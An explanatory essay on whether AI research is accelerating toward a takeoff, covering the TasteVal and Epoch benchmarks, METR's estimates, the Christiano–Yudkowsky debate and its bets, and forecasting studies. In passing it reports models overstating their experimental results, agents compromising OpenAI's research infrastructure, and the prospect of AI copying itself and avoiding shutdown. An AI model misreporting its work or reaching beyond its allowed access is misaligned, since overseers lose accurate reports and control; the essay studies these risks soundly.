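An AI that writes code quickly may still choose the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately from coding. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. The test had eight research problems, such as choosing training data, and each run had 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each problem under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

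Models were scored by how much computing they needed to match an expert's final result. A model that needs 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. At the new rate, three doublings take nine months instead of 42, so models gained nearly three years on the earlier trend in nine months. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing and compared only the final scores, they found no break in the trend, with scores doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

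Both results come from the same runs. Scores rise quickly at the start of a run and then flatten, and where the curve is nearly flat, a slightly better model reaches a given score much sooner. If doubling the computing power adds only 5% to the score, a model that is 10% better needs about a quarter of the computing power to reach the same score. As with EfficientZero, someone looking for a sudden acceleration or a steady trend could find either by choosing the measure after seeing the results. The multiplier is more relevant to takeoff because laboratories are short of computing power, while the final score is a better guide to whether models are finding results that experts could not.

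Jaffe and Sherburn also work out what would follow if the faster trend continued and applied to all of a laboratory's research. In AI Futures' model, the chance that better research judgement alone would set off an accelerating takeoff rises from 51% to 88%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range if AI did all the research. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Automating the last part of the work may therefore matter much more than automating the earlier parts, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects.

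Their problems were unusually tidy, though, since each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run, and they rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a harder test. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the method.

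In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents worked on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. *rTaste* (2026), a separate study of research agents, cites this work as evidence that agents are poor at judging when they have enough evidence.

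These failures can be reconciled with TasteVal's results. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found that the better ones mostly combined published techniques. None contained a component missing from the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so a well-defined problem with 40 hours of computing may not require invention. Models can beat experts at finding a good combination of known methods and still fail when they need a new method or have to decide for themselves whether an answer is good enough.

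Estimates of the overall pace are harder to reconcile. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up drops when it includes other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz takes the report to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI might improve itself without people in less than a year. Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal figures that such forecasts do not reflect real work.

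Both readings are reasonable because they rest on measurements of different stages. Anthropic's index measures what finished models can do on well-defined tasks, while OpenAI's figures measure how often an agent can handle a colleague's request unsupervised. A laboratory can speed up a lot while its agents fail half the time, provided that the failures do little damage and people catch them, but it will need those people until the agents become more reliable.

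### Patterns that would count against each view

A rising share of tasks completed by agents will not settle much, since both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect it. The test is how the pace of research responds. Suppose AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people have to do the rest, so that the pace is 1 ÷ (1 − share). The table compares this with an invented case in which AI's help makes little further difference until it can do the one crucial part:

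| Share of research AI can do | Pace if the gain is gradual | Pace if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 100 times |

A year or two of AI research at five or ten times its old pace, without runaway acceleration, would count heavily against Yudkowsky. He would have to explain why an AI that did most of the work of improving AI stayed mediocre at it for so long. It would count heavily against Christiano if the pace stayed near double while agents took over almost all the routine work, then rose fiftyfold within one or two model releases. He could not explain the jump by saying the field had been neglected, because AI research is now among the most crowded fields.

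The length of the final stage would be even stronger evidence, but it would come too late to use. Cotra described a range from two hours to two years for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI. She understood Christiano to think two years likely and two hours out of the question, and Yudkowsky to be unsure across the whole range. If Yudkowsky spreads his probability evenly over the thirteen doublings between two hours and two years, he gives the last one, from one year to two, about 8%. If Christiano gives it 50%, a step of that length would be 2.7 bits of evidence in his favour. Yudkowsky's even spread would give a 49% chance to a step that took less than a week. If Christiano gave that 2%, such a step would be 4.6 bits of evidence against him.

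### Whether anyone would see it in time

On the gradual path, outsiders could probably tell that the pace had increased. A fivefold pace is well above the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR obtained from different analyses. But the measurements are slow. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published a week later. In Christiano's simplified sequence, the second doubling after AI takes over lasts three months, so an equally long investigation that started when the doubling did would publish its results about when the doubling ended.

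Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But the review came out almost four months later, on 5 November, and METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. A threshold gives limited warning if experts with access to private data are still unsure months later whether a model has crossed it.

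Anthropic says it redacted much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions because the information could help other developers move faster. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders have little means of checking this.

Detecting the change also helps only if somebody can act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra models further because they might have critical hacking abilities. The company could slow a particular model quickly, as the computing Astra used in the affected work fell by 59% in a week. But other models took up about 85% of the computing Astra gave up.

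Voluntary restraint also conflicts with the companies' plans. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures.

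On the threshold path, the pace of research would give almost no warning. The best early sign would be agents succeeding at things they still cannot do, and Epoch AI's test comes closest to measuring this. If agents went from 15% of a human method's gain to 40% and then 80% over several releases, people would have time to prepare, but they would not if agents went from 15% to well over 100% in one release. The test is difficult to repeat because new models learn about published methods, so each round needs a discovery that the models have not seen. The laboratories have the best supply of such discoveries and the strongest reasons to keep them secret.

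## Whether a view that makes few predictions can be tested

If AI crosses a threshold in its ability to improve itself, the clearest evidence will arrive when it is almost too late to use. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore spent much of late 2021 arguing about whether any earlier evidence could show which of them was right, and about which of them had to specify that evidence.

### Who owes a forecast

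Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 kept surprising the kind of people who found Christiano's essay persuasive. When the two talked, Christiano answered that if you say this, you have to "say something in advance about what you expect to happen". He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. His own suggestions included benchmark scores one, two or five years ahead, the value of AI companies, and progress in solar power. Christiano said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts were about as good as his own where they disagreed.

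Yudkowsky replied that he was confident mainly about a late stage, after AI has left "the metaphorical atmosphere" and its turbulence. Until then he expected business as usual and Christiano expected smooth growth, so both would forecast the next few years by extrapolating the same trends. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write down his predictions for the next five years and take credit for those that came true. He said Dario Amodei had earned credit this way by predicting that larger language models would keep improving. Christiano thought this would achieve little, because his forecasts all felt boring to him and nobody could compare them with Yudkowsky's.

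Someone can consistently be sure of the outcome of AI progress and unsure how AI will get there. One defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that someone could use physics to show that people will one day reach the Moon without being able to show what rockets will do in the next five years. But if Yudkowsky's confidence comes from an argument about the outcome, events along the way, such as AlphaGo, can't add to it. Christiano was willing to accept a disagreement with no testable consequences, provided Yudkowsky stopped claiming that his own worldview had predicted events well and the rival worldview had predicted them badly.

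Christiano did not always follow this rule himself. He said that any forecasts one could derive from Yudkowsky's view for 2015–2020 had been "much more wrong than right", though a view that implies nothing about those years can't have been wrong about them. To avoid this problem, he argued that the view should imply something, because if a strange prototype can go straight from useless to world-ending, others should sometimes go straight from useless to extremely valuable. The inference is reasonable, but Yudkowsky only partly accepted it, because he expected regulators to keep most valuable prototypes off the market.

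### What the "Prophecy" rules out

Yudkowsky called Christiano's forecast "the Prophecy" and tried to find out which outcomes would contradict it. Christiano had said that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. Yudkowsky asked whether an old-fashioned program for laying out chips would count if the chips let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the whole field had to move twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether that included the journal editors. Christiano explained that he meant the field's overall output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice.

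In that case, Yudkowsky said, a single human gatekeeper could prevent the Prophecy from ever coming true, and he asked whether this would prevent a takeoff too. Christiano said it would not, and that he himself would have been wrong. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, and then one day changed their minds.

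By the end of this exchange, Christiano had stated a condition, how it could fail, and an exception. He gave two more examples of what his view ruled out. His forecast would be wrong if AI developers had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors by 2025, but not if the field merely felt crazy by then. He also held that if an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence in a day, some system years earlier must have been able to do it in a month. These claims do rule things out, but nearly all of them concern the takeoff itself. Yudkowsky was complaining about the earlier parts of the Prophecy, which he thought could come true in many ways without leading to the ending Christiano described.

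Yudkowsky also doubted in 2021 that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Researchers now have a rough measure. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This comes close to Christiano's condition, although the estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. In the sequence Christiano sketched, the next doubling would take six months, so Anthropic would reach about four times its old pace by April 2027, counting from October 2026. He offered the sequence as an illustration, but it shows that an abstract forecast can become testable once someone finds a way to measure the quantity in it.

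Yudkowsky's view is harder to test. Christiano asked whether graphs of performance would look distinctive as AI reached what Yudkowsky calls the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky said that the decisive technology might produce no big jump on existing tasks at first, but improve much faster on tasks that were not yet popular. New technologies do sometimes arrive this way, but his answer means that a smooth record on existing tasks is only weak evidence against his view. Christiano also wondered whether Yudkowsky expected machine learning to run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance. Yudkowsky did not make that prediction. If he had, the progress of the past five years would be evidence against his view.

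### Concrete examples and dull results

Yudkowsky thinks arguments for gradual progress persuade people partly because they are too abstract to picture. He wrote an imaginary exchange with Simplicio, who expects somebody to build an AI that doubles the world economy over four years but can't improve itself. Yudkowsky asks what kind of AI this would be, and why nobody builds a human-level one in the meantime. He gives Simplicio no good answer because, he says, people like Christiano never offer a concrete picture to draw on.

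Asking for a detailed story is a good way to expose hidden assumptions. Simplicio's story, for example, requires businesses everywhere to adopt the AI within about a year, regardless of regulations. But a detailed story is always less probable than the general claim it illustrates, so Christiano could be right about gradual growth even if he is wrong about every product. He did describe one path, in which people build "crappy coding assistants" and then slightly less crappy ones. Coding tools now earn tens of billions of dollars a year and have not set off a takeoff. This partly answers Simplicio, though the tools are nowhere near doubling the economy.

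Readers of the transcript had a similar argument about GPT-3. The forecaster Matthew Barnett plotted how well successive language models predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, so he did not find it very shocking. Gwern Branwen replied that hardly anyone cared about that score. People were impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, and Gwern asked who had predicted in 2018 how large a model would have to be to do this. Barnett could not name anyone. But he argued that a missing forecast counts against a theory only if its supporters had predicted something else, and he had not seen Christiano's allies call GPT-3's abilities impossible.

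Yudkowsky compared Barnett's reasoning to a shell game, in which people point to a smooth line underlying abilities that improve in jumps, then tell everyone to expect AGI's abilities to improve smoothly. Barnett was right that GPT-3 did not refute Christiano. But nobody had foreseen the skills that mattered from the smooth line, so it does not show that people would foresee them next time.

Christiano's main reply to vivid examples was that people have to weigh them against all the results that surprised nobody. He said he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky, such as a paper reporting an unexpectedly large gain, but saw more evidence on the other side. He wanted to bet in advance because he did not trust his own hindsight. He imagined questions on which Yudkowsky gives "something crazy" a 20% chance and Christiano gives it 5%. The table shows how much evidence twenty unrelated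 questions of this kind would provide.

| Surprises among 20 questions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 to 1 for Christiano |
| 1 | 6.5 to 1 for Christiano |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 for Christiano |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| 4 | 16 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

Suppose two of the twenty questions produce a surprise. Those two alone favour Yudkowsky by 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, but including the other 18 results gives Christiano a slight advantage. A list containing AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many other tasks people were watching at the time. Christiano still can't dismiss surprises just because they are uncommon, since a third would return the advantage to Yudkowsky.

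### Why they made hardly any bets

Christiano hoped to make a batch of small bets with Yudkowsky. If Christiano gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%, Christiano would gain a factor of two if none of them happened. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.6. They made only one bet, on the mathematical olympiad.

One obstacle to betting was that Yudkowsky could not collect on the questions he cared about most until the world was about to end. He named three events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in some four-year period, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Only the economic doubling was left to bet on, because Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much and thought nobody would spend $10 trillion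 on a model until after the main danger had passed.

In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano sketched terms for a bet on growth. Yudkowsky would win once there was clearly no time left for four years of fast growth, for instance if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano called it "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out only shortly before the end and on somewhat arbitrary conditions. Yudkowsky had said earlier that there would be a tiny benefit in hearing Christiano admit, with six months to go, that Yudkowsky was right.

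Paying the pessimist in advance avoids this problem. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before any catastrophe. He explained, half in jest, that he was trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets, so his beliefs can't be inferred from the odds. The bet also depends on the date of a catastrophe, not the shape of the takeoff. Yudkowsky would win if a slow takeoff killed everyone in 2029 and lose if a fast one did so in 2035.

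A second obstacle was that neither man expected the next few years to surprise him much. When they discussed OpenAI's Codex, Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano forecast how it would develop, and offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to choose a figure and bet on whether the result would be above or below it. He doubted that he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky if a product stagnated, since only a big jump in value would count against his view. Yudkowsky would also have won a bet on "anything else" if Codex stagnated, even though stagnation is no evidence of a fast takeoff.

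People who disagree can usually find something to bet on if they look long enough, but the bet may have little to do with their disagreement. Scientists who study consciousness have met the same problem in projects where supporters of rival theories design experiments together. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes how looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral matters. A theory that an experiment doesn't directly test may also need extra assumptions to make any prediction, so its supporters have little confidence in that prediction. The olympiad bet was a bit like this.

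Christiano first suggested that if an AI won gold, readers who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. One reader thought an increase of about 5% was more sensible. Another said the bet compared what each man had come up with in a few hours, when people wanted to compare their models of AI. Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much. He said worldviews are rarely falsified and more often "modestly undermined".

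### The side forecasts of 2021

The two men also made several forecasts in passing, and some can now be checked. Most clearly, Christiano predicted that Nvidia's markup on AI chips would shrink and its shares would lag. He admitted that he had lost the same bet the year before, when Nvidia's shares rose by 70% and his other semiconductor shares by 50%. Yudkowsky asked what period he meant, and they never settled on one. Over the next year Nvidia's shares fell somewhat further than TSMC's, so Christiano was narrowly ahead, but by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares had done far better.

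The markup did not shrink either. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 65% in the year to January 2022 and about 75% three years later. This means its prices went from about 2.9 times direct cost to about four times. Part of the increase came from selling more AI chips and relatively fewer gaming chips, so the markup on any one kind of chip may have changed less. Christiano's error is almost no evidence for or against AI crossing a threshold.

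He guessed machine translation was worth about $100 million a year in 2021 and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold a year. Yudkowsky thought use could jump, but doubted anyone could charge much for it. Annual doubling would give $3.2 billion in 2026. Nobody can properly check that forecast, because people now translate with general chatbots, and the companies that run them don't report how much of their income comes from translation. Even an accurate revenue figure would mostly reflect how many firms were selling the same service.

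They disagreed more clearly about romantic chatbots. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky expected the chatbots to reach $1 billion before AI had the "freedom of the road", and Christiano had to ask what he meant by that. At the end of 2025 neither industry seemed to have reached its figure. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, provided about 14 million trips that year, which would bring in $280 million at a guessed $20 a trip. The tracking firm Appfigures expected companion apps to earn about $120 million from app stores in 2025, an estimate that leaves out some Chinese services and everyone who treats a general chatbot as a partner. The chatbots had earned a larger share of their target, but which industry gets there first depends mostly on road-safety rules and loneliness, which have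 little to do with takeoff.

Christiano also listed broader points on which he expected to forecast better than Yudkowsky:

| Christiano's expectation in 2021 | How it looks now |
|---|---|
| Developers are fairly likely to spend $1 billion on training one model | Right. Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about that much |
| Nearly all income from AI will come from areas that earned almost as much in recent years | Doubtful. Business spending on coding tools grew from very little to $34 billion a year in about two years |
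| Yudkowsky overestimates DeepMind's lead over its rivals | Right. OpenAI and Anthropic have often been ahead of it since |
| Yudkowsky expects powerful AI too soon | Doubtful, given how fast AI has improved since 2024 |

The row about income has the most bearing on takeoff, because Christiano's economic argument implies that large markets should seldom appear suddenly. Coding tools are only a partial exception, because programmers had used weaker versions for years. Spending on training supports his claim that investment comes first, but Yudkowsky did not object to large investment in itself. The other two rows concern which company leads and when powerful AI will arrive, so they do little to distinguish a gradual takeoff from an abrupt one. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for any of the four, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio.

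### What counts as a track record

In May 2022 a forum user called Jotto999 criticised Yudkowsky's habit of describing himself as a better forecaster than others. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 compares him to a financial pundit who always says that trouble is brewing, adds that nobody can predict recessions, and takes the credit whenever the market falls. People who want credit for forecasting, on this account, have to meet four conditions:

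- They publish the forecasts beforehand.
- They word them so clearly that everyone later agrees on whether the event happened.
- They attach probabilities, so that others can check whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.
- They make enough forecasts to rule out luck and selective memory.

Yudkowsky had mocked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for revising their AI forecasts slowly, in a direction he said was predictable, but he had not submitted his own forecasts for comparison. He gave several reasons for not naming dates, including that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions and that he thought talking about when AGI would arrive was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who regularly tells people they are doomed does not protect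 their mental health by leaving out the date. In the same post, Jotto999 did credit Yudkowsky for his bets with Caplan and Christiano.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to such a narrow meaning of "track record". People normally judge the chemist Linus Pauling by his discoveries and his poor arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, neither of which he stated as a probability. Bensinger also complained of a double standard, because Jotto999 had promoted an essay criticizing Yudkowsky's record even though the essay met none of the four conditions. Jotto999 replied that it is fair to point out remarks that look wrong even when nobody can score them. Bensinger thought a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would be useful but would supply only 1–10% of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about AGI.

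Jotto999 is right that the Hanson debate can't serve as a scored record, and Bensinger is right that hardly anyone on either side would meet the four conditions. Christiano's remarks about Nvidia, for instance, included no probability or date. Jotto999 thinks success with short-range questions is some evidence of good long-range judgement, which some people deny. People who have proved reliable over three years may still fail over thirty, but Jotto999 considers them a better bet than people who never checked. A scored record would have shown whether events surprised Yudkowsky or Christiano more often, which was what they disagreed about. It would have been less informative about the threshold, because both men expected to make similar forecasts for the years before it.

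### A search for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt to find early tests. It studied disagreement about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, not about takeoff, but its researchers faced the same difficulty. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in spring 2023. All of the worried participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The participants read, talked by video and summarised each other's arguments, and the researchers judged the summaries to be good.

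| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said the arguments did not cause what little movement there was. Supporters of rival theories elsewhere seem somewhat more flexible. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the researchers who had joined such projects described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

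The institute also asked the participants to look for "cruxes", meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their views as much as possible. A question can be expected to bring two people together only if they disagree about its answer. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 20%. She would raise this to 25% if evaluators found dangerous abilities in an AI by 2030, and lower it to 12.5% if they did not. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they will, so her expected future estimate is still 20%:

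0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 20%

A sceptic who gives that discovery only a 20% chance expects her to come down to 15%:

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 15%

If the sceptic also thought the discovery had a 60% chance, he would expect her estimate to stay at 20% on average. Christiano and Yudkowsky roughly agreed on the probabilities for most near-term questions, so they had no reason to expect the answers to bring their views closer together.

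One of the best real questions, much like the invented one, was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of their top questions would close the gap by about 5% on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. At that rate, halving the gap would take about 14 unrelated questions, and the researchers don't know how closely their questions are related. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities were weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

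The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see AI seek power in harmful ways or help to create lethal technologies. Sceptics tended to distrust arguments with many steps and to assume that the world changes slowly. Worried participants started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. One reader of the results suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a longer argument than someone who says that such things have never happened. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but argued that people with good forecasting records had little to lose by changing their minds, so their refusal to do so was a strong sign that the arguments were weak.

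Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%, which is far closer than their forecasts for this century. They differed most about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. These disagreements are about facts and causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a similar pattern in what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on a popular podcast. Such disagreements can be tested in principle, but the sceptics' median date puts the decisive test more than four centuries away.

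Answers to most of the institute's questions are due by 2030 and will show which group forecast the 2020s better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in the same groups' forecasts for 2100.
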